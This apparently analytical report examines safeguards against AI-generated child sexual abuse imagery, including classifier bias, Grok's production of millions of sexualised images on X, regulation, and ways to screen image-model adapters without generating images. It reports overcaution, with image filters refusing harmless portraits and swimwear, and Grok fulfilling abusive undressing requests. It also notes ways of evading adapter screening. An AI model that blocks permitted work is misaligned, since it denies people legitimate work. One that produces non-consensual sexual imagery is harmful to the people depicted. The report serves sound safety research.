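OpenAI also published a model card, the first for a CSAM classifier according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes free moderation tools, has integrated the classifier into its software and had long campaigned for such documents. In the card, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, that it has not tested the classifier on video, and that precision on the test set can differ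 greatly from precision on real traffic.

The classifier is free for organisations that OpenAI approves, which must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST notes that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of others report little or nothing, often because they lack tools. If smaller companies adopt the classifier, reports may rise even if the amount of abuse material stays the same.

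### Unequal protection

The most troubling result in the model card is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 39 per cent of the images tagged as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the rate of 10 to 16 per cent for the other groups.

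Thorn warned in 2024 that automated tools might have this kind of bias. OpenAI's figures now show how large it can be in a current product. The figures come from one test set, and the tags use US racial categories, which are a poor measure of appearance. Differences in the children's ages or in image quality may also explain part of the gap. But whatever the cause, if the test set resembles real material, the classifier protects Black children less.

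Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the result. Other developers of CSAM classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products are better or worse. Criticising only the company that disclosed a problem would give the others a reason to stay silent. This is a fair defence of publishing the result, but not of the classifier's performance. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

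Until then, a company that uses the classifier has imperfect options. It could lower the threshold for every image, which would raise recall for Black children but also produce more false positives. It could add a second classifier trained on other data, such as images from the UK's police database, in the hope that it makes different errors. Hash matching and prompt checks don't depend on how well a classifier recognises a child in a new picture, so they can catch some of the images it misses. A platform that only receives uploads has no prompts to check, so the gap in recall matters more there.

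### Wrongful refusals

A wrongful refusal occurs when the system declines a harmless request or blocks a harmless image. OpenAI's two 2026 system cards and Google's three model cards do not give a rate for wrongful refusals. This makes the rates of unsafe images hard to interpret, because a system that refused every request would show no unsafe images.

In OpenAI's April test, the grading model found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 images from instant mode. OpenAI probably has data on how many of these its checks would have blocked, but did not report it. A better test would use harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as swimwear advertisements, medical illustrations and family photographs on a beach.

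Most of the public evidence consists of complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained that since 15 July 2026 Google's image service had refused portraits of a farmer in a wheat field and a woman holding a notebook, though it still accepted one of a smiling woman on a white background. In another thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, a professional user reported that the filter had treated a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle as sexual content, and others said they could no longer use the model for swimwear or lingerie campaigns. Because people don't post when a filter works, these complaints can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that some refusals had no plausible connection to abuse.

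Developers have reason to accept some wrongful refusals, because a user whose harmless picture is blocked can usually rephrase the request, while the victim of an abusive picture may be unable to undo the harm. This argument is strongest for sexual images of children and real people. It is weaker for nudity in general, where a broad filter mostly affects artists, doctors and adults making lawful material.

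Some providers have tried to make their filters more precise instead of simply stricter. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing harm in the real world. Training a model to return a safe version of a picture has a similar purpose, since the user still gets an image. In the September test on hostile prompts, both new models produced safe images significantly more often than Images 2.0 and blocked significantly fewer requests, without a measurable increase in unsafe images. It is still unknown whether users with harmless requests also met fewer refusals.

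As with Amazon's scan, the right threshold depends on what the provider does after a picture is flagged. A provider can block the picture automatically, but should require a higher score or a human decision before banning a user or reporting them to the authorities.

### Privacy and human review

A provider that checks every request, upload and output inspects the material of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of it is intimate, such as a photograph of a rash or of a child in the bath. Hosted services already process these files, so an automatic check reveals little more to the company. The intrusion is greater when an employee looks at a flagged picture. In the example with 10 million images, employees would look at about 10,000 harmless ones, so a lower false positive rate protects privacy as well as saving work.

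Providers can also limit what they keep. Hive deletes the original file once it has the embedding, and OpenAI advises developers to hash email addresses and usernames before sending them as identifiers. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but they don't make users anonymous, because an identifier has to link a person's requests to be useful. Deleting everything would hinder investigations when an image really is abusive, because the police need the file and account details. A reasonable compromise is to delete harmless material quickly and keep what a reviewer has confirmed as abusive for as long as the law requires.

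Human reviewers can recognise a medical photograph or a false match that a classifier gets wrong, and a person has to decide before the company accuses a user of a serious crime. OpenAI (2025) says it combines automated systems with human review. But at one minute per image, reviewing the 10,090 flags in the example would take one person about 168 hours, or four working weeks, and would turn up 90 abusive images. A small company can't do this every day, and reviewers who see little but false alarms may start to overlook real cases.

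Ranking flagged images lets reviewers start with those most likely to show abuse. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* notes that Google offers other companies a classifier that assigns each image a priority for review. Companies must still choose between leaving some of the remaining images unexamined and hiring more reviewers.

Better classifiers can also reduce reviewers' exposure to traumatic images, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, because they sort much of the material before anyone has to look at it. But if precision rises and recall does not change, reviewers see fewer images overall and the same number of abusive ones, so a larger share of what they see is real abuse. A provider with an excellent classifier therefore still needs to limit reviewers' hours and blur images by default.

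## The Grok episode: a hosted service with weak safeguards

Outsiders usually can't find out what people ask a hosted image generator to make, because the requests are private. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. It has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned, and in late 2025 any X user could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. The results appeared publicly, so researchers could count them.

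### From easier editing to partial blocks

In August 2025, xAI had already introduced a "spicy mode" on Grok's own website that could generate full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The report, by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers Grok's images before and after the restrictions. Its timeline shows that requests on X to undress people in photographs escalated throughout December.

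On 29 December X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Those nine days include the first two days of easier editing, so the change did not produce a surge of this size until Musk's post drew attention to it.

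Plain requests were enough, so users didn't have to trick the system. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users (the *New York Times* dates this to 8 January). The number of images fell considerably. But subscribers could still make the same pictures, because the paywall didn't filter requests.

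X announced technical blocks on 14 January. It said that nobody would be able to use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. X also planned to block such images elsewhere in its Grok feature, but only in countries where they are illegal. The announcement did not mention the separate Grok website, and journalists at The Verge could still make such edits the next day, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

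### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classified 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that the full set included 3,002,712 sexualised images, 23,338 of which appeared to show children.

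A sample of this size can't support such exact figures. The sampling error for the share showing children is:

p = 101 / 20,000 = 0.505 per cent

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / 20,000] ≈ 0.050 percentage points

95 per cent range = p ± 1.96 × standard error ≈ 0.41 to 0.60 per cent

Applied to all the images, this gives a range of about 18,800 to 27,900. The estimate of 3 million is much more precise, with a sampling error of about 1 per cent either way.

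These ranges do not include classification errors, which may be larger. Age is hard to judge from a generated picture. If the analysis misclassified an adult as a child in one in 500 of the other sexualised images, about 26 of the 101 would be wrong. It may also have missed some children.

CCDH also defined sexualized images broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition included photorealistic images of people in sexual poses or situations and people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Vergnolle goes too far when she writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and not every image in CCDH's category meets the legal definition of CSAM. Some may well be criminal, but establishing how many would require a legal assessment of each image.

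CCDH did not examine the prompts, the source photographs or whether anyone had consented, so its total may include fictional adults generated from text as well as altered photographs of real people. AI Forensics' data provides some of the missing evidence. Of the posts it collected that mentioned Grok's account, 95 per cent were replies to other people's posts, and 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be men. This suggests that many users were altering photographs of other people, although a reply alone doesn't prove that the person depicted objected.

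Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that there were at least 1.8 million such images. AI Forensics' first study, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), instead counted people in "minimal attire".

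| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | About 20,000 |
| Dates of images | From 29 December, over 11 days | 1–7 January | 25 December–1 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

The results are more consistent than they look. AI Forensics found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same proportion applies to images, about 43 per cent of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the *New York Times* figure. AI Forensics also found that 2 per cent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the share CCDH found for children, but it includes fully clothed people and 18-year-olds.

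X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible in posts on X. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct web address.

### Tests after the restrictions

When AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X again on 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. But the separate Grok website and app could still produce much more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts.

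On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The group doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such requests were. Some of the content may have been lawful adult fiction, but the conversations also included deepfakes of politicians and images of people who appeared to be minors, which AI Forensics reported to the French authorities.

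Reuters tested refusal more directly in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. After X had announced its restrictions, nine reporters sent Grok requests with photographs of fully clothed people, and in many requests they said that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of these, the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to degrade the person, according to TechStory.

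When a request stated that the person had not consented, even a check that only examined the text had enough information to refuse.

In a second batch, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases, or 67 per cent, down from 82 per cent in the first. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The Independent reported that Reuters couldn't determine whether the cause was a change to the model, a new policy or randomness. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

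Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every request, usually with a warning about non-consensual content.

### The companies' responses

On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok. This doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, because most of the images it covers could be without nudity.

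xAI said less about its safeguards. When Reuters asked about its findings, the company repeatedly sent an automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies". The news outlet Euronews received the same reply when it asked about AI Forensics' analysis. As Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports, Euronews also tried a sexual request on 20 January. Grok declined and answered that xAI had introduced blocks. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence, and a single refusal can't outweigh Reuters' tests.

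xAI has also taken action against a user. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Legal action may deter others, but it comes after the service has produced the images.

### Weak safeguards or high demand

The number of abusive images depends on two things:

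abusive images = abusive requests × share of them that the service fulfils

Counts of images on X can't separate the two, and both probably changed in January. Musk's post and the press coverage brought in more users, and the paywall then excluded most of them. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for periods ranging from five days to about three weeks. Some users may also have lost interest or worried about the police. There is no control group, such as a similar service with the same publicity but no new restrictions, so nobody can calculate how many images X's measures prevented.

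The drop in AI Forensics' figures is ambiguous for the same reason. Verified users, who pay for their accounts, made 22 per cent of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If 10 per cent of their images had always shown minimal attire, compared with 65 per cent of everyone else's, the average before the paywall would have been 53 per cent, and the paywall alone could explain a drop to about 10 per cent. Such a wide gap between paying and non-paying users seems unlikely, so X had probably improved its filtering too, but these data can't show how much each change contributed.

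Reuters' comparison is better evidence about safeguards, because the reporters controlled the requests. It shows that services with broadly similar abilities can differ greatly in what they refuse. The rivals' results strongly suggest that xAI could have declined these requests too. The rivals may not refuse every abusive request, though, and OpenAI's own later tests still found a small share of unsafe images.

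The restrictions on X also left people free to use the separate app or website. AI Forensics found this material there, but nobody measured how many users switched. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation on the app and website to subscribers. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. That shows a failure to remove images, though some may have been made before the restrictions.

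Apple and Google could also have restricted access to the Grok app. Both had removed similar "nudifying" apps by other developers, but Engadget reported in January that they had left Grok in their stores.

### Investigations

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act covers chatbots only if they have certain functions, such as letting users interact with each other or searching the web. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images, but not xAI's conduct as the generator's developer.

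Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the case remains open. In October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. It stopped examining X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful material after X fixed a weakness in its age checks that was not directly related to Grok. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

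The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026 and had not announced a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

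Commentators disagree about how far the Act applies to Grok. AI Forensics wrote in January that the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and app, so harmful functions could remain there while regulators put pressure on X. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. The EU's new ban on nudification systems covers the generator itself, but it took effect almost a year after the images appeared.

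Other authorities are examining possible breaches of data protection or criminal law. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and in April Musk did not attend a hearing to which prosecutors had summoned him. In June Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### Lawsuits

Several people who say that Grok produced sexualised images of them have sued. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee filed a case over abuse images that a user had allegedly made from pictures of them. In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, 2026). The British MP Jess Asato, who had campaigned against AI-generated pornography, wants xAI to delete images of her and prevent Grok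 from making more. Her case tests how UK privacy law applies to AI systems (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, including SpaceX, now the parent company. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their central claim, that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. The states are therefore challenging Grok's design as well as the images users made with it. Months earlier, SpaceX had estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

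## Open-weight models and testing without generating images

xAI could restrict Grok within days because the service ran on its own computers. Refusal and output filters bind only the party that runs them, so once a developer has published a model's weights, protection depends on what the weights can do and on who distributes altered versions.

### Where control remains

The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and can first clean the training data, erase concepts from the model and test the result. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, acknowledges in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models alone cannot fully prevent misuse. Offenders will keep trying to alter a model after its release, so others also have to intervene.

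Hosting platforms are in the best position to do so because they have the model file, its description, the sample pictures and the uploader's account, and can refuse the upload before anyone else downloads it. In practice, platforms mostly act later. Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to stop the generator on its own website from producing CSAM, but Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues report in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) that it still depends on users and outsiders to tell it about harmful uploaded models. A joint protocol from AISI and Thorn suggests monitoring, access controls and response procedures for hosts, but following it is voluntary.

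Payment companies and search engines have less direct control. Offenders sell customised models for significant profits, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so a payment company can damage the trade by dropping a seller, but this doesn't affect people who swap models for free. A search engine can make a site harder to find, which mainly affects people who don't already know the address.

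Criminal law can also apply to distributors. Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, someone who runs, maintains or moderates an online service in order to facilitate child sexual abuse can go to prison for up to ten years. The Act also makes it a crime to possess a guide to creating abuse images. Most of its provisions take effect only when ministers appoint a date, and in August 2026 the official text still listed these offences as not in force.

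The Act treats ordinary hosts more leniently. In the Scottish version of the offence concerning CSAM generators, a company that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This is fair to honest platforms, but it gives them little incentive to screen uploads, because a platform that never does so is less likely to find out what it is storing.

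### How many altered models circulate

Figures on abusive variants are scarce. The UK government's factsheet cites one anonymous web page, found by the IWF, with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The page is evidence of organised distribution, but a single page isn't enough to estimate how many abusive variants exist.

Civitai has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters of all kinds in a single month. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by AISI researchers of 63,288 image-generation adapters on a large hosting platform. Only 21 per cent came with detailed training records. For another 45 per cent, the records gave little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify descriptions, so nobody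 can count abusive adapters by searching the descriptions.

The effect of removals is just as uncertain. The companies that signed Thorn's principles reported removing hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery, but nobody knows what share of the abusive models this was or how many people had already downloaded the removed ones. Removing a model does not delete copies people have saved, so screening an adapter before publication is much more useful than taking it down after a complaint.

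### Why developers can't simply test

To find out whether a model has a harmful ability, engineers usually give it prompts and inspect the results. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that testing for CSAM this way is illegal in the US, whatever the tester's intention. In the UK, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced "significant legal risk". A developer may therefore release a model without knowing whether its safeguards prevent it from generating CSAM.

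Researchers test with substitutes such as adult nudity. These tests can show that a method fails, but not that suppressing nudity in general will also suppress sexual images of children.

### Authorised testing in the UK

The Crime and Policing Act creates a "technology testing defence" for organisations authorised by the government. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains how it is meant to work. Ministers set out the defence in regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Home Secretary can then authorise particular testers without a further vote, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

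The defence covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography as well as CSAM. According to Hanson's letter, it also extends to other material related to child abuse, such as advice on grooming. Authorised organisations could also possess models specialised for CSAM, which would otherwise be an offence under the same Act.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, including AI developers and charities. It is helping the Home Office design safeguards that stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Ministers promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

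The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that a spokesperson for the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. This objection is serious because careless developers are the least likely to volunteer. But it would be hard to require all developers to test their models while authorising only a small group of testers, unless those testers also examined other companies' models.

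### The position in the EU and the US

The EU's new ban requires providers to have safeguards that demonstrably work, but the most direct test, trying to generate abuse images with the model, may be a crime. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers acts committed "without right", which leaves member states some room to permit handling abuse material for purposes like science or crime prevention. Whether a developer can legally run such a test therefore depends on national law.

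Clear exemptions will matter more after the planned update to the directive, because a researcher who adapts a model to test how easily its safeguards fail could come close to committing one of the new offences. Governments will have three years to bring their criminal law into line after the EU formally adopts the text, according to *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

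In the US, testers would need Congress to create a protection like the British one. This protection would let developers check their safeguards directly and fix failures before release. The main argument against it is that every test that gets past the safeguards creates an illegal image, perhaps one that resembles a real child whose picture was in the training data. Offenders might also claim to be testing, but requiring permission in advance largely solves this problem, since someone without permission would have no defence. Authorised testers would still create illegal images, so any exception should allow only as many as a test needs and require their secure deletion.

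A platform that receives thousands of adapters could not test each one this way even if the law allowed it. It needs a method that works without generating images.

### Gaussian probing

In April 2026 Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, published such a method. An older technique for auditing adapters needs a few images of the concept in question, which would be unlawful for CSAM. Gaussian probing needs only random noise:

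1. The program loads the adapter into its base model and creates a set of random noise inputs, called probes. Every adapter gets the same probes.
2. The model denoises each probe over 30 steps without a text prompt. At each step, the program records the activations in chosen layers, meaning the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its noise estimate.
3. The program averages the activations over all steps and all probes. The result is a list of numbers whose length is the same for every adapter.
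4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known types, uses this list to decide whether the new adapter is harmless, specialised for adult sexual content or specialised for CSAM.

The program never decodes the result into a picture. For an adapter Δ, the list of averages is:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)]

Here νⱼ is one of the m noise probes, T is the number of denoising steps, and Hₜ is the set of activations at step t. Suppose there are two probes and three steps, and one activation is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the first probe and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the second. Its averages over the steps are 0.4 and 0.5, so it contributes their mean, 0.45, to the list.

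The method works only if an adapter's purpose affects these averages. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the adapter's changes to the weights are small, the activations shift roughly in proportion:

Hₜ(Δ, ν) − Hₜ(0, ν) ≈ Jₜ × Δ

Jₜ measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. A LoRA adapter changes the weights in only a few independent directions, so the activations also shift in only a few. If adapters trained on similar content shift the activations in similar directions, a simple linear classifier can tell adapters apart by the type of content they were trained on. Only an experiment can show whether they do.

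Some related methods search for the inputs that best reveal an adapter's purpose. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because such inputs might cause the model to generate CSAM, and searching for them might count as intent to generate it.

### Tests on adult content

The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier could not rely on recognising one typical configuration. They used three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. They then compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used a compressed version of the adapter's raw weights.

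Both methods were almost perfect when the training and test adapters came from the same image collections. In a harder test, the researchers trained the classifier without adapters from one harmless and one pornographic collection, then tested it on adapters made from those two. Gaussian probing did better on SDXL, while the raw weights did better on the other two models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues nevertheless prefer Gaussian probing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, the classifier that used raw weights could also tell two harmless collections apart, which Gaussian probing could hardly do. The raw-weight classifier had therefore probably learned quirks of the collections as well as their content. Those quirks don't fully explain its results, though, because it also did well in the harder test, on collections that neither classifier had been trained on.

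Another experiment better supports the researchers' preference for Gaussian probing. They collected about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai and changed the weights in a way that did not alter what the adapters had learned. The AUROC of the raw-weight classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. People trying to evade screening would soon defeat a method that fails after such a change.

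### The 100 per cent result

For the test on CSAM, authorised organisations held the adapters, and the academic researchers never possessed them. The other two classes consisted of around 1,000 adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter, but there were few of them:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Identified | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
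| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the sample size. If the true recall is r, the chance of finding all n adapters is rⁿ. With 18 adapters, this chance is still 5 per cent when r is 0.85, so finding all 18 doesn't rule out a method that misses about one CSAM adapter in seven.

The calculation also assumes that the tested adapters resemble those a platform would receive. The CSAM adapters came from authorised organisations' existing collections, which are less likely to include well-disguised ones. The CSAM adapters also came from different sources than the harmless and adult ones. If their makers typically used different tools or settings, the classifier may partly have recognised traces of those tools or settings.

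WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying these models, but that figure is for recall only. The classifier wrongly labelled 4.21 per cent of harmless adapters as CSAM on FLUX, and below 1 per cent on the other two models. It also flagged about 2 to 4 per cent of the adult adapters. Some of those may have been trained on abuse images, but nobody has checked. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice.

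Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters in a month, 50 of them specialised for CSAM, and the method finds all 50. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 1,000 others, and its precision is:

50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8 per cent

A false positive rate of 4.21 per cent would produce about 4,200 false flags and reduce precision to 1.2 per cent. This higher rate may be more relevant, because 69 per cent of the adapters in AISI's survey were for FLUX models.

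Reviewers would find these flags harder to resolve than flagged pictures because they can't legally generate images to see what an adapter does. They would have to rely on the sample images, the training records and the uploader's history, or pass the file to an authorised tester. A flag is therefore a good reason to delay publication and investigate, but not enough to accuse the uploader of a crime.

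### Reading the adapter's weights

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at AISI presented a method that doesn't run the model at all. The method needs no graphics processor, which makes screening cheaper, and it avoids any legal doubt about running the denoising steps on an adapter that may be illegal.

An adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to each weight matrix it changes. Like any matrix, ΔW can be split into simple components, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

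ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v describes the input that triggers the change, u describes what the change adds to the layer's output, and σ is the change's strength. The method keeps only u₁, the output direction of the strongest component. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) has a single component, with σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0). Doubling every entry in the matrix raises σ₁ to 10 but leaves u₁ the same, so u₁ reflects what the adapter has learned to add, regardless of strength.

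The program joins the u₁ vectors from a set of layers into one list (12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5) and passes it to a simple classifier.

Africa and colleagues tested the method only on harmless substitutes. They trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds and textures. The face adapters used synthetic pictures of children, young people or adults. The researchers also ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the same adapters:

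| Task | Reading the weights (AUROC) | Gaussian probing (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling age groups apart | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Telling groups of related species apart | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Telling seven kinds of subject apart | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing. Africa and colleagues recorded activations from one part of the network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several layers because that worked better. The two methods make some different mistakes, and combining them raised the AUROC on the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995. A platform could therefore use the method that needs less computation on every upload and add probing for uncertain cases.

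Africa and colleagues also tested the age classifier on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, and it did not assign any of them to an age group with more than 70 per cent confidence. When they trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's estimated probability that an adapter depicted children rose steadily with the share of child faces in the mixture.

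But an adapter for drawing children is usually harmless. A picture-book illustrator might use one, and the age classifier would probably flag it. To find adapters for abuse images, a platform would also need a classifier for sexual content, and nobody has shown that two classifiers trained on separate, lawful subjects can recognise an adapter that combines them. Gaussian probing has been tested directly on CSAM adapters, though on a small sample. The evidence for reading the weights is more extensive but indirect.

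### What screening can miss

Both methods examine one adapter at a time, but people often load several together or merge them into one file. Two individually harmless adapters may produce abusive images in combination, just as a model can combine innocent training pictures into abusive ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude combinations and merged models from their definition of the problem. Africa and colleagues trained each adapter on a single concept and list stacked adapters among the limits of their tests.

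Someone may also disguise an adapter so that it seems harmless in ordinary use. When Africa and colleagues trained disguised adapters on faces, the AUROC for telling age groups apart fell from 1.00 to 0.83, though for children it was still 0.96. They compare 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the method beat chance by less than they suggest. They also found two other moderately effective ways to evade the method, and withheld the details.

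Each base model needs its own classifier, which is a particular problem for Gaussian probing. Authorised organisations have to collect enough CSAM adapters for a new base model before anyone can train its classifier, and by then offenders have been using the model for some time. Classifiers trained on lawful substitutes could be ready on the day the model is released.

No platform can screen a model that people share only in private. The police could still use these methods on a seized computer, where an adapter may have no description and an officer should not have to generate images to learn its purpose. That would help with investigations and prosecutions, but only after the offender had been able to use the model.

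Screening can also block too much. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which abilities are unacceptable, and that automated filtering without clear rules and human oversight could become censorship. Removing adapters made for CSAM leaves little room for disagreement, but using the same tool to remove every adapter for adult content would be much more debatable.

### Should developers publish the weights?

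Open weights let people edit private photographs without sending them to a company, and let small firms build products without depending on a few large providers. They also help safety research. The main studies of concept erasure used open models, and outsiders could not have developed either screening method without access to weights. Keeping a model on the provider's computers does not make it safe, as the Grok case shows.

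The strongest reason not to release a model's weights is that publication is irreversible. If someone later finds a weakness, the developer can't fix it in existing copies. The developer also can't stop others from training adapters for purposes it would never have allowed.

Supporters of open release can answer that withholding another model will not stop offenders from making abuse images, because capable open models already exist. This is largely true of still images, but it is less convincing when a new model can do something the older ones can't. According to the UK government's factsheet, AI-generated abuse videos improved dramatically during 2025, and a new open model can give such an improvement to people a hosted service would refuse. Developers should therefore ask how much their model would add to what offenders can already do.

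By that standard, there is a good case for publishing a model that was trained without sexual content and is no more realistic than existing open models. The case is much weaker for a model that can depict nudity and turn one photograph of a real person into convincing video. Its developer could offer it as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, if open models of similar ability have appeared by then or the developer has found safeguards that last.

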